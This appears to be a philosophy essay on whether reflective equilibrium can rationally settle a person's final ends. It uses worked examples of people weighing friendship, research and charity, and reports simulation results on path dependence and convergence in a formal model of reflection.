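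David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976), argued that "means" is too narrow a translation of Aristotle's phrase, which covers anything that contributes to an end, including its parts. Good conversation, for example, is part of a good dinner party, not merely a cause of one. Wiggins pointed out that people often begin with a vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying career, and have to work out what would count as one. They may revise the description when they see what is possible.

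In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Richardson developed this idea into a theory of how we can determine our ends rationally. He calls the main step specification. A person specifies an end by adding details, such as when, how or for whom, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. Owen might specify "help strangers" as "give a tenth of my income to whatever prevents the most deaths". Giving the money is a way of helping strangers, not merely a means to helping them. He also doesn't need a rate of exchange between strangers and friends if he can specify both ends so that he can pursue them together.

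A person can specify almost any end in many ways, so Richardson needs to explain how choosing among these specifications can be rational. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he proposes that people should choose the one that makes all their ends fit together best, and that a trained perception of the situation helps them notice which ends are involved. He extends this to ultimate ends using Aristotle's procedure. Aristotle starts from the general agreement that happiness is the highest good, then gives the word content by examining what people say about it.

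This is close to reflective equilibrium, with ends among the things a person adjusts. But Richardson doesn't expect a formula for fit. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of the book, Garver quotes his view that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own". Richardson presumably wouldn't expect a score like the one in Beisbart and colleagues' model to settle Owen's choice.

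Specification also makes it easy to abandon an end without noticing. Owen could specify "help strangers" as "give directions to tourists", which would fit perfectly with his friendships and research, but he would then have given up nearly everything that made him care about strangers. To prevent this, he has to check each version against his judgments about why the end mattered, as well as his other ends.

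All of these accounts start from ends a person already has. In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz explained how someone could have a reason to acquire a new one. He called an end maieutic, from the Greek word for midwifery, if a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. For example, a woman who wants a career she cares about must come to care about something in it for its own sake, such as her patients' health. Her first aim gives her a reason to take up medicine, but once she cares about her patients, their health is a final end for her. Means-end reasoning can therefore lead people to new final ends. It helps Owen less, because he already has more final ends than he can serve, and pursuing any of the three would satisfy the wish for something to live for.

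### Narrow reflection on three ends

To apply reflective equilibrium, Owen has to state his ends as judgments. He writes down five judgments and rates his confidence in each.

- Being a close friend to a few people is worthwhile for its own sake (9).
- Discovering how something in nature works is worthwhile for its own sake, even if nobody uses the discovery (8).
- A stranger's suffering matters as much as anyone else's (8).
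- He was right to leave his laboratory for three weeks when his friend Martin's wife died, though he missed a deadline (9).
- It would be wrong to spend 4,000 on a trip with friends when the money could protect strangers from malaria (5).

Reflecting narrowly, he first tries the principle that he should always relieve as much suffering as he can. This fits his third and fifth judgments, but he could probably have relieved more suffering in those three weeks by doing something other than keeping Martin company, so he rejects the principle.

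He then specifies his ends in a way that fits better. He will go to his friends when they are in serious trouble, spend his working time on research as far as his job allows, and give a tenth of his income to strangers, keeping the rest to spend as he likes. These rules are compatible with his third judgment if it means only that a stranger's suffering is as bad as anyone else's, not that he must respond equally to everyone's. The rules contradict his judgment about the trip, but he held that judgment weakly, so he gives it up.

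He can now turn down the agency, because he couldn't reach a friend in trouble while working abroad for most of the year. But he can't use the rules to choose between the college and the research post, and his only explanation for why strangers should get a tenth is that he already gives about that much.

### Wide reflection on the same ends

In wide reflection, Owen also considers arguments that might upset this arrangement. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that if we ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if our clothes get muddy, we also ought to save distant strangers when we would give up little by doing so. Owen is certain that he should save the child, and he can't find a difference between the two cases that he thinks would justify treating them differently. His confidence that it would be wrong to spend the 4,000 on a trip rises from 5 to 7, so he restores that judgment.

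David Lewis, by contrast, thought it legitimate not to make great sacrifices for distant people, according to Nolan (2021) in *What Would Lewis Do?*, and called universalistic ethics "a betrayal of our particular affections". Owen agrees about Martin, because someone who comforts a bereaved friend only when there is no better use of the time is not much of a friend. But loyalty doesn't require expensive trips, so he decides to keep his rule about friends in trouble and raise his giving from a tenth of his income to a fifth.

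Next he learns that four other groups are working on the same problem, and that one of them would probably solve it within two years of when he would. He imagines reading tomorrow that another group has found the answer. If he wanted only the discovery, he should be delighted, but he would be miserable. He has wanted people to understand how bats tolerate viruses, and he has also wanted to be the one who finds out. He judges that only the first is worthwhile, though he still wants the second. Since his work at the research post might bring the discovery forward by only two years, he lowers the post's rating for science from 9 to 7.

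He then looks for a problem that nobody else is likely to solve, and finds an opening at an institute that studies a neglected tropical disease. The institute is four hours by train from his friends. He rates the job 4 for friendship, 7 for science and 7 for strangers. It matches the research post on science and scores higher on the other two ends, so he turns down the research post.

| | After narrow reflection | After wide reflection | Still open |
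|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Friends come first when they are in serious trouble | Unchanged, with an argument in its favour | How much ordinary time friends should get |
| Science | Unchanged | Understanding is worthwhile, but being first is not | What to do about still wanting to be first |
| Strangers | A tenth of his income | A fifth of his income | Why a fifth and not more |
| Job | Agency ruled out | Research post ruled out, institute added | Institute or college |

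The institute now totals 18 and the college 16. The college would score higher if Owen gave friendship more than 1.4 times the weight of each other end, since at exactly 1.4 both jobs score 19.6. He has narrowed his question to whether friendship deserves that much weight, but he can't settle it with his principles. He could now imagine each life in detail, as Rawls recommends, and see which he would rather have. That would be reasonable, because he would be using his desires to choose between lives he has already judged to be good.

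### Brandt and the desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy (*A Theory of the Good and the Right*, 1979) is a more radical alternative because it leaves out Owen's value judgments altogether. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt took the idea from existing therapies in which confronting patients with facts seems to help change what they do. Brandt inferred that it also changes what they want, and he kept only the confrontation with facts. The exposure to facts must be repeated, vivid, and at an appropriate time, with no influence from anyone's prestige, no evaluative language, no reward or punishment, and no artificially induced states such as relaxation.

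Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires, which correspond roughly to final ends. These desires persist even when a person isn't thinking about the likely consequences of satisfying them. He called an intrinsic desire irrational if it would not survive the test, and rational otherwise.

Suppose Owen spends ten minutes every evening for a month picturing children with malaria, Martin alone in his flat, and how few scientists anyone remembers after fifty years. His desire to help strangers grows stronger, and his desire to be first with a discovery does not change. His desire to outdo his brother, who is also a scientist, disappears. By Brandt's test, the desire to outdo his brother was irrational and the other two are rational.

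Wide reflection overlaps a good deal with Brandt's procedure. Owen used facts about the competing groups and imagined their success vividly, and he would distrust any end that he could keep only by ignoring the facts. Both procedures can lead him to give up a desire that was strong at first. But his desire to be first, like Ruth's desire to be remembered, passes Brandt's test simply because the facts don't remove it. He can't use his judgment that being first isn't worth wanting, because Brandt's procedure excludes evaluative language.

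Brandt excluded evaluative language so that a person's desires would respond only to facts and logic, and not to other people's values. He also doubted that judgments could gain credibility from fitting together if none of them was credible to begin with. In *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium* (1990), Brandt compared what Rawls's method shows with what we learn by asking which moral system fully rational people would want for a society they expected to live in all their lives. Excluding evaluative language would protect Owen from a famous colleague who told him that only discoverers matter, but not from a father who told him the same thing when he was six, because a desire he learned that early might survive any number of sessions. Sennett reports a related criticism from Norman Daniels, who argued that Brandt could not consistently require a justification to rest on facts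 and logic alone and also to appeal to people's actual or rational desires.

Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life would resist the process, and he counted them as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it makes rational the desire of a man who eats compulsively despite knowing the danger, and that of an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Sennett also questions why every desire must be either rational or irrational. He suggests calling a desire irrational if the process alters it, rational if the process creates or strengthens it, and non-rational if the process leaves it alone. Owen's desire to help strangers would then be rational, and his desire to be first would be non-rational.

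This seems an improvement, but it still classifies desires only by how a person happens to react. If picturing sick children every evening had numbed Owen until he no longer wanted to help, the desire to help would have been irrational on either version. Sennett objects more generally that Brandt leaves no room to ask whether a person should react that way. The procedure also does little to solve Owen's original problem, because he still wants friendship, discovery and the good of strangers, and can compare them only by how much he wants each.

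### Lewis and what we would want to want

Lewis came closer to wide reflection, though he too explained value through desire. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) starts from the rough definition that values are exactly the things people would tend to value under ideal conditions. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as vividly and completely as possible what having it would be like.

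A person's attitude to his own desires matters in Lewis's theory but not in Brandt's test. Murphy (1999) notes a similar contrast between Brandt and Peter Railton, who identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed. Brandt also requires less information than Railton, only the "established facts". Suppose Owen imagines a career in which he publishes every result before his rivals, and finds that he wants to be first but would rather not want it. Being first is then not a value for him on Lewis's theory. He reached the same conclusion in wide reflection through a judgment.

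Lewis's test and wide reflection can also give different answers. Suppose Owen imagines being perfectly impartial, so that he cares no more about Martin than about anyone else, and he recoils. If he would still recoil under full imaginative acquaintance, he is not disposed to value perfect impartiality, even if he can't answer Singer. In wide reflection, Singer's pond argument would give him a reason to question his reaction. He might suspect that he recoils because he can picture one friend far better than thousands of strangers. Lewis could say that full acquaintance would include picturing the strangers properly too. But nobody can do that, so Owen would need arguments to help him guess how he would react if he could.

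Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, examines Lewis's claim that our values cannot differ from what we are disposed to value. He thought nobody had described in convincing detail how they could. She offers the case of someone who is anxious to keep her surroundings very clean and neat but doubts that this has great value. Lewis could answer that the woman doesn't want to have this concern. A harder case is an athlete who is glad she craves winning because the craving gets her out of bed. She wants to want to win, yet she thinks winning is worth nothing in itself. To exclude her, Lewis would have to count only people who want to have a desire for its own sake, not for its effects.

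Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an account of our ordinary concept of value, though it might be a good proposal for changing that concept. She then considers the objection that asks why people should care what they are disposed to value. She suggests that people ask whether an end has value in order to work through the question in thought and feeling, not merely to learn a fact about their dispositions. Someone who wanted to do this would not want an oracle to give them the answer, just as a reader starting a thriller would not want to be told who the killer is.

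The comparison seems wrong for Owen, who has a job to accept and might be grateful for the oracle. Still, if the oracle told him that strangers matter more than friends and he couldn't see why, he would probably go on caring about his friends as before. He would need to work through the reasons to change what he cares about.

Owen could accept Lewis's theory and still use wide reflection, because the theory defines value and wide reflection is a way to find out what has it. Brandt and Lewis both assume that there is a definite fact about what a person would want in the conditions they describe, but some critics dispute this. Smith (1989) proposed another dispositional theory, on which all rational creatures would share the relevant desire if they reasoned correctly.

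### Does coherence give a reason to want anything?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* points out that whether a person has reason to hold an attitude is a different question from whether it coheres with her other attitudes. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to choose final ends by how well they fit together. A man who collects old railway timetables might live near the best auction house, work nights so that he can attend the sales, and have friends among the other collectors. His ends would support each other much better than Owen's do, but they would fit together just as well if he had arranged his life around bottle tops. The fit among his ends therefore can't give him a reason to want timetables instead of bottle tops. Owen could also make his own ends fit better by dropping all his friends, but that would be a poor reason to drop them.

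Richardson's account suggests a partial reply. A person who specifies his ends begins with things that already seem worth pursuing, and he notices others in particular situations. When Owen saw Martin after the funeral, he already had a reason to care about him, and he didn't conclude that he should stay by checking how well staying fit his research plans. He needs coherence only to decide what form his friendships should take alongside his other ends. This seems right about Owen, but the reply relies on his starting ends and perceptions being sound. The collector also has starting ends, and he sees an 1880 timetable as something to treasure.

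Coherence is also unstable. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) argues that coherence, as philosophers normally conceive it, can't be enough for rationality, because a minor change in circumstances can radically alter which goals fit together best. If Owen gives friendship about 1.4 times the weight of his other ends, a slightly faster train could make the institute the best fit, and a slightly slower one could make it the college again. Friendship and research both take years, so he would achieve little if he moved every time. That gives him a reason to stay with his choice even when another fits slightly better. But this reason only concerns how he pursues his ends over time, and the collector could use the same argument to keep collecting.

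Elijah Millgram has both used coherence among goals to model decisions and criticized it. In the 1990s, he and Paul Thagard proposed that people decide by finding the most coherent set of actions and goals, where an action coheres with a goal it helps to achieve. One principle in their model gives some goals priority for reasons other than coherence. Coherence can then pass support from one goal to another, but it can't be the only source of that support, which is the main point of the objection.

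In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argued that people learn from experience what matters. On this view, Owen might discover that teaching is worthwhile by doing it for a time, and the collector might discover at his hundredth auction that he is bored. Experience gives both men evidence beyond the fit among their existing ends. This evidence is not decisive, since a person's upbringing may influence what he finds rewarding just as it influences his judgments.

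Millgram also denies that equilibrium and coherence are the same thing. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, he compares the method to a political party revising its platform, changing one part to keep a faction from leaving and another to satisfy a different faction. The platform may reach an equilibrium, but nobody should expect it to be coherent. Owen's rules look rather like this. He gives a fifth of his income to strangers because Singer's argument troubled him, and Martin is why he gives priority to friends in trouble, but he has no single view that explains both rules.

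Millgram thinks reflective equilibrium is clearly the right method for grammar. A language works as a means of communication only if its speakers mostly know how to use it, so correct usage can't differ too widely from what they judge correct. To justify using the method on final ends, we would need a similar link between what is worth wanting and what people judge worth wanting. Lewis's theory would supply part of that link, because it defines value by how we would respond under ideal conditions, which include full imaginative acquaintance. But most people judge with much less acquaintance than that, so even on his theory they might be badly wrong about what has value.

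He also suggests a different use for the method. Someone whose views have reached equilibrium could take this as a sign that it is time to adopt unfamiliar and critical views, perhaps tentatively, as if they were his own. The collector might ask a friend who finds timetables dull to explain what the collector is missing, and then try to see his own life as the friend does.

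## Whether one person's reflection has a single result

Owen read Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child before he considered David Lewis's remark about particular affections, and he ended up giving away a fifth of his income. If he had read them in the opposite order, he might have decided first that loyalty to his friends needed no defence, treated Singer's argument as a clever puzzle, and continued to give a tenth. He would not regard the order of his reading as a reason to give either amount.

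According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls acknowledged that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that her starting judgments or the "course of reflection itself" may affect which principles she settles on. He then set the question aside, saying that reflective equilibrium is "a kind of psychology" and doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Setting it aside is reasonable for someone describing people's sense of justice, who can report that a person could have reached either of two equilibria. It is less helpful to a person deciding how to live, because she can only live one way.

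### How reflection can end in different places

D. W. Haslett argued in 1987 that a person's principles and judgments might fit together in several ways. Ruth's four entries are an example. In the formal model, she could end with any one of them and get the same score, and the method gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The order in which someone resolves conflicts can also affect the result, even if they reason sensibly at every step. Ruth's view that only pleasant experience is worth having (7) conflicts with her judgments about wild places (4) and friendship (9). Suppose that whenever two entries conflict, she gives up the one she is less sure of. If she starts with wild places, she gives up that judgment, because 4 is less than 7, and then gives up the view about pleasure when she compares it with friendship. If she starts with friendship, she gives up the view about pleasure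 first, and then has no reason to give up her judgment about wild places. In the first order, she gives up the judgment about wild places because of a view that she no longer holds by the end.

Ruth can correct this by noting why she gave up each entry and restoring it if she later rejects the reason. She would find it harder to correct an order effect in which one case changes how the next one seems to her, as happened to the philosophers who read about the boxcars. Tristram McPherson has objected that the method's outcome may be arbitrary for reasons like these.

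One person's reflection can also have different results depending on the weights she gives to fit, simplicity and faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues describe three ways to set these weights. The method itself could prescribe a narrow range, the right weights could depend on the topic, or each person could choose her own. The last option covers more of the ways people actually change their minds, but the method then gives little specific advice and can look arbitrary. The problem is worse for final ends, because a high weight on simplicity favours valuing few things. A person's taste for simplicity could then influence which ends she chooses, even though she never asked whether simplicity deserved so much weight.

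David Copp (1985) objected that a person can revise her judgments even when the relevant facts stay the same, so the standard by which she justifies her principles drifts over time. The formal model limits this drift by measuring faithfulness from her original commitments. In a pool of seven sentences, reversing three original commitments lowers faithfulness by 0.184. If she instead reverses one a year and measures faithfulness only from the previous year's commitments, each reversal lowers it by 0.020, for a total of 0.061, about a third as much. Few people remember exactly what they thought three years ago, so their judgments could drift a long way without their ever noticing a large change.

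Not every change of this kind is a fault. If Ruth cares less about professional standing at fifty than she did at thirty, she may have learned something about it, or she may just have grown used to having it. She has better grounds for thinking she learned something if she can name what changed her mind and would have accepted it as a reason at thirty. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Knight for the point that drift is compatible with fixed moral facts, since a person's beliefs can become better justified while the facts stay the same. This is true, but it doesn't help Ruth tell whether her own beliefs have become better justified.

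Daniel Bonevac went further in *Reflection Without Equilibrium* (2004), arguing that the adjustment of principles and judgments need never settle. In the formal model it always does, but the proof assumes a finite set of sentences and a fixed standard for scoring. Real people meet new arguments, and their standards change as they reflect. A man might read a novel that makes him impatient with simple theories, then a work of philosophy that makes him impatient with exceptions, and alternate between these two outlooks for years, even though each change is an improvement by the standard he held when he made it.

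### Two equally good endings

Beisbart and colleagues' third example, case C, shows how much two tied results can differ. It uses the same seven abstract sentences as their other tests. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4 and s5 and rules out s6, while s2 implies s5, s6 and s7 and rules out s4. We can give the sentences concrete content that keeps these relations. Clara, a composer, accepts s3 through s7 and has no view on s1 or s2.

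| | Start | People first | Work first |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: The people one loves come before everything else in a good life | No view | Accepts | Rejects |
| s2: Great work comes before everything else in a good life | No view | Rejects | Accepts |
| s3: Losing touch with a brother is a loss, even if neither minds | Accepts | Accepts | No view |
| s4: A composer should miss her own premiere to sit with her dying father | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
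| s5: A life spent only on comfort is wasted | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| s6: A painter did right to leave his family for work he could do nowhere else | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| s7: An unfinished symphony is a loss, even if nobody would have heard it | Accepts | No view | Accepts |

The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In step 1, Clara looks for the theory that scores best with her five judgments, and two tie at 0.970. One consists of s2 and s3, and the other of s1 and s7. Suppose the model randomly selects the first.

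In step 2 she adjusts her commitments to fit this theory. She accepts s2, rejects s1, and no longer thinks that the composer should miss her premiere. Her score rises to 0.987. In step 3 she removes s3 from her theory, because a single principle is simpler (score 0.991). Leaving s3 out in step 1 would have lowered account by 0.086, but now that everything else fits, it lowers account by only 0.020. In step 4 she also drops the judgment about the brother, because it no longer follows from her theory (score 0.992). Steps 5 and 6 change nothing, so she has reached a fixed point.

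If the model had picked the other theory in step 1, Clara would have ended up putting people first, with the same score. Both endings are full equilibrium states, but they agree on only one of the seven sentences, that a life spent on comfort is wasted. They contradict each other on four, and on each of the other two, only one ending includes a view.

Clara's original judgments also implied that both general views were false, and she may have been right. The painter is a counterexample to putting people first, and the composer to putting work first. A principle that sometimes puts people first and sometimes work might have let her keep all five judgments, but the pool contains no such principle. Part of the trouble is therefore that she considered so few options, and wide reflection could help with that.

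In case D, Beisbart and colleagues change one starting judgment, so that Clara now begins by thinking that the painter did wrong to leave his family. This breaks the tie. Putting people first scores 0.998, because she has to drop only her judgment about the symphony, while putting work first scores 0.982. Putting people first would also score higher if she had no view about the painter, with 0.998 against 0.992.

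So one further judgment can settle which of two ways of life a person prefers. This is encouraging if Clara has good reason to be sure about the painter, but worrying if she has just read a flattering biography of him. Exact ties like the one in case C would also be rarer if the model accounted for how sure she was of each judgment. But if she were only slightly surer about the composer than about the painter, her result would depend on that difference, and people's confidence can change that much from week to week.

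### How often simulated reflection has several results

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on a much larger scale in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They ran four versions of it, two with the original squared penalties and two with unsquared ones. In one version of each pair, the person can choose any theory or any set of commitments at each step, as in the original model, and in the other she can change her view of only one sentence at a time. They generated 200 sets of implications among six to nine sentences and combined them with random starting commitments and 36 sets of weights, making 576,000 set-ups. Where options tied, they followed every branch instead of picking one at random, which gave about 4.1 million branches.

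According to the chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, more than one state tied for the best score in 58% of the set-ups (62% with squared penalties and 54% without). Set-ups had about five best states on average, though some had many more. With squared penalties, the number of best states grew as the weight on systematicity rose. Best states also lay further apart when faithfulness had less weight. This is awkward for anyone who hopes the method will correct prejudices, because giving faithfulness less weight frees a person from a bad starting point but also allows her equally good results to differ greatly.

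A person who follows the steps will also miss many of the best states. *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that in the original version of the model, 76% of the different endings were best-scoring states, but only 49% of the best-scoring states were reached by any branch. When the person could change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people think, the share of endings that were best-scoring fell to 33% with squared penalties and 45% without. The share of best-scoring states that were reached fell to 27% and 14%, respectively. Beisbart and colleagues' earlier figure of 95% came from a single set of implications and one set of weights. So even if Clara followed every branch and always arrived at the same place, she might have missed another result that was just as good.

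The weights can matter even more than the ties. For the versions without squaring, Freivogel and Cacean prove in an appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, that if account has more weight than faithfulness, every best-scoring state is a full equilibrium state. If faithfulness has more weight, every best-scoring state keeps all the person's initial commitments, including any contradictions among them. Each commitment she changes to fit her theory adds up to the weight of account to her score and subtracts up to the weight of faithfulness, so the larger weight always decides whether the change improves her score. She would therefore resolve every contradiction if account had a weight of 0.31 and faithfulness 0.29, and none if the weights were swapped, though nobody could say which pair describes her better.

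With squared penalties the change is gradual. But Freivogel and Cacean point out that the original model includes no reason for squaring, so whether a tiny difference in weights matters depends on a mathematical choice that has nothing to do with ethics.

In their *Summary*, they decline to draw general conclusions about how well the model performs, because no version did best in every respect and the results depended heavily on the set-up. The simulations also don't show how often actual people face ties. The implications and starting commitments were random, whereas a person's judgments are usually somewhat connected and vary in strength. On the other hand, actual topics involve many more sentences. Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's article on trolley cases uses 25, which allow about 850 billion sets of commitments. The simulations give good reason not to assume that a person's reflection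 has a single result, but the 58% figure is not an estimate for Clara or anyone else.

### Whether full information would settle the matter

We might hope that multiple results come only from ignorance. Clara considered only seven sentences, and she might reach a single verdict if she knew everything about both lives. Rawls's deliberative rationality, Brandt's exposure to facts and Lewis's full imaginative acquaintance all seem to require something like this knowledge.

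In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questioned whether one person's reflection has a single result. To compare two lives fairly, a person apparently has to know what each is like from the inside, and reading about them may not be enough. If she tries them one after the other, her memories of the first will change what the second is like for her. Someone who has spent twenty years as a lawyer in a city can join a closed religious community, but she can't find out what that life is like for a person who has never known another. If she tries the community first, she may see the city differently too. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she would then have to take in dozens of lives at once, many of them lived with beliefs she had learned were false while living others, and Sobel doubted that she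 could then judge them.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a person can appreciate depends on her character. A timid woman can't learn what an explorer's life is like for someone who loves danger unless she comes to love danger herself, and then she may no longer appreciate the quiet life as she used to. Perhaps no character would let a person appreciate every life. And if the experiences would change her enough, the timid woman has little reason to accept the judgment she would reach after them.

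Sobel's and Rosati's arguments undermine a natural way of choosing between two equilibria, which is to prefer the one that a fully informed self would reach. If new experiences change the person who judges, there may be as many fully informed selves as there are ways of becoming informed. Information may still be useful. For example, the timid woman might reject exploring after a fairly brief acquaintance with both lives, whatever order she tried them in. Reflective equilibrium also doesn't require anyone to live every life before reaching a conclusion.

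The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of herself would value. There are many ways to idealise her, such as giving her more facts, more time, more intelligence or a longer life among different people, and the resulting versions might value different things. To say which of them matters, she has to rely on what she cares about now. Carlsmith still thinks she can learn from imagining these versions, but at some point she may have to decide what to value, because there is no existing answer to discover.

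He seems right that present judgments must play some part. If an idealised Clara who had lived for ten thousand years reported that nothing mattered except the colour of stones, the present Clara would want to know how her idealised self had reached that conclusion before she gave up music. She would be using wide reflection to assess that verdict. But every question about ends need not be open in this way, since many idealised selves might agree that torture is bad and friendship is good.

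### What to do with several results

Some philosophers, including Catherine Elgin and Tanja Rechnitzer, accept that a person may be justified in holding any of several results. Brun describes a similar claim about logic, that two people could start from the same judgments, resolve the conflicts among them differently, and arrive at rival logics that are each in equilibrium and so justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds, following T. M. Scanlon, that judging two equilibria equally justified is no less objective than judging one better than the other.

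This response is honest, but it means that if Clara puts work first, she must admit that she would have been equally justified in putting people first, and that a random choice made the difference. Knowing this should make her less confident that the painter did right. Two logicians can each work with a different logic, but Clara may have to make a single decision on Tuesday about whether to visit her father.

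A more cautious response is to treat as settled only what every result shares. For Clara, that is the judgment that a life of comfort is wasted. If she keeps only that judgment, as both her theory and her sole commitment, her score falls from 0.992 to 0.967 because she has dropped four of her five starting judgments, so her position is worse by the method's standard. The approach would work better for Owen. If every order of reflection leads him to turn down the vaccination agency and the research post, he has ruled out two of his four jobs without assuming that his reflection has a unique result. But neither of them can list every possible result, and the simulations suggest that a person following the usual steps may miss half of them or more, so a judgment that looks settled might be missing from a result that person never reached.

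Clara could instead add constraints until one result remains. She might take into account how sure she is of each judgment, look for a background theory about what family ties do for people, or spend a month caring for her father. Constraints like these often help, as the extra judgment in case D did. But each needs its own justification, and a person can choose them with an answer in mind. For example, if Clara asks only about the value of families and not of symphonies, she will probably put people first. If she would have rejected a constraint had it favoured the other result, it gives her no reason to prefer this one.

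The remaining response is to let the person choose. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose Owen can't rank the institute and the college. If they were equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra 500 a year at the institute, would make it the better job. If he still can't rank them after the improvement, that suggests they weren't equal, though he may just not know which is better. On Raz's view, Owen has good reasons to take either job and doesn't act against reason whichever he picks.

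The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equal, but she thinks people can still compare them, and calls them "on a par". In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that a person can give himself a new reason by committing himself to something. If Owen commits himself to the neglected disease that the institute studies, he has a new reason to take that job. Commitment can create a reason in this way only when his other reasons have failed to settle the matter.

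Raz's and Chang's accounts help more when the results differ over what to pursue than when they contradict each other about what is true. Clara can't make the painter's choice right by committing herself to the view that it was. But she can commit herself to composing, and organise her own life around it, without concluding that work comes first in every good life. She would then keep her judgment about the dying father and leave the general question open. This seems the best use of choice here. But after ten years of composing, she will probably find it easier to see the value of great work than the value of anything she gave up for it, and she may mistake this effect of her commitment for evidence that she chose well.

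### Reflecting again in a different order

A person can look for path dependence by repeating her reflection along a different path. Ruth has already considered going through her list from the other end after some weeks. If she keeps a record of her revisions, she can also return to the first point at which two changes seemed about equally good, make the one she rejected, and continue from there. Freivogel and Cacean suggest that future versions of the model could backtrack along branches in a similar way, to escape endings that are not the best available. It would also help if a friend chose the order in which Ruth meets the arguments, since she might otherwise start again with the ones she likes.

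Repeating the process will usually reveal an even split but can easily miss a rare alternative. If half of all orders led Ruth to keep wild places and half led her to give them up, the chance that five independent attempts would all agree is 1 in 16. But if only one order in ten led her to give them up, all five attempts would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Her attempts also won't be independent, because she remembers what she concluded last time and may want to be consistent. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of a single result than it would be if they were independent, while disagreement is good evidence that order matters.

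Ruth can test the weights without trying every combination. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights give the same best-scoring states, so does every mixture of them. In the model, then, a person needs to try only the most extreme weights she considers reasonable. Outside the model, Ruth could ask what she would conclude if she cared mainly about explaining her judgments, then mainly about having a simple outlook, and then mainly about keeping what she started with. If she would keep friendship in all three cases, she needn't worry much about the exact balance.

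If two attempts disagree, she should look for where they diverged. She may find a mistake, such as an entry she gave up because of a view she later rejected, and correcting it may bring the two results into agreement. She may find that one attempt took place in the week of a promotion vote, which may have influenced her judgment. If she finds that both paths were reasonable, she knows which question is still open and can decide whether she needs to answer it before she acts.

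## Whether different people's reflection leads to the same values

Careful reflection can lead one person to more than one set of values, so two people who start with the same judgments may end up with different values. Most people start with different judgments. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee "interpersonal convergence", in which different people's reflection leads them all to the same result.

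People can agree about value and still pursue different ends. Owen can accept that composing is worth doing for its own sake without ever writing a note, and Clara can accept the same about his research on bats without doing any herself. They disagree only if one of them denies something the other accepts. Folke Tersman similarly distinguishes sets of beliefs that differ from sets that are incompatible. Two sets differ if one contains a belief that the other lacks, and they are incompatible if one contains a belief that the other implies is false. Suppose Ruth thinks time alone in wild places is worth having whether or not she enjoys it. Clara's views differ from Ruth's if Clara has never thought about this, and are incompatible with them if she thinks nothing is worth having unless someone enjoys it.

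### Hopes and doubts about agreement

Norman Daniels hoped that wide reflection would make moral disagreement more "tractable". If two people accept different principles because they hold different background theories, they can look for evidence about those theories. Suppose a colleague tells Ruth that professional standing is worth having because people who stop caring about it lose interest in the work. They can try to find out whether that is true. If he can't say why he thinks standing is worth having, they have much less to investigate. Michael DePaul expected wide reflection to bring people closer together but to leave a few significantly different moral views.

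In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a person has a reason to do something only if everyone, once fully rational, would want her to do it in her circumstances. If fully rational people would want different things, there are no such reasons. He was optimistic that they would converge, partly because people who argue about morality often come to agree. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter read him as making convergence a condition of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Disagreement between actual people doesn't refute Smith, since none of them is fully rational. Someone whose strange values were perfectly coherent, like the eccentrics Sharon Street imagines, would be a counterexample only if she counted as fully rational.

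Critics have doubted since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium leads people to agree. Peter Singer and Richard Brandt thought that initial differences would survive it, because the method preserves too much of what people start with. Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson added that new differences can arise during reflection. Kelly and McGrath suggest that a good method should lead people who follow it flawlessly to agree over time, so lasting divergence would count against reflective equilibrium. Sem de Maagt has made the most extreme version of the complaint, that there might be as many results as starting points.

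### Simulated pairs of people

Freivogel tested these expectations with the formal model of narrow reflection. He generated 13,000 random sets of implications among seven sentences and, for each set, random starting commitments for two imaginary people, which gave him 26,000 runs. Every run used weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. He counted only runs that reached a full equilibrium state, because he wanted to know whether people could disagree even after the method had worked as well as it can.

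Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium state, and 10,440 of these (77%) reached only one. In 2,444 pairs, each person reached only one result, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) the two results were the same. In a related set of simulations, a typical set of implications allowed about 22 different results. If two people each reached one of 22 equally likely results at random, they would agree about 5% of the time. Some results are reached from many more starting points than others, so the true rate of chance agreement is probably higher. Even so, 27% suggests that the method contributes somewhat to agreement, though nearly three quarters of these pairs ended with different views.

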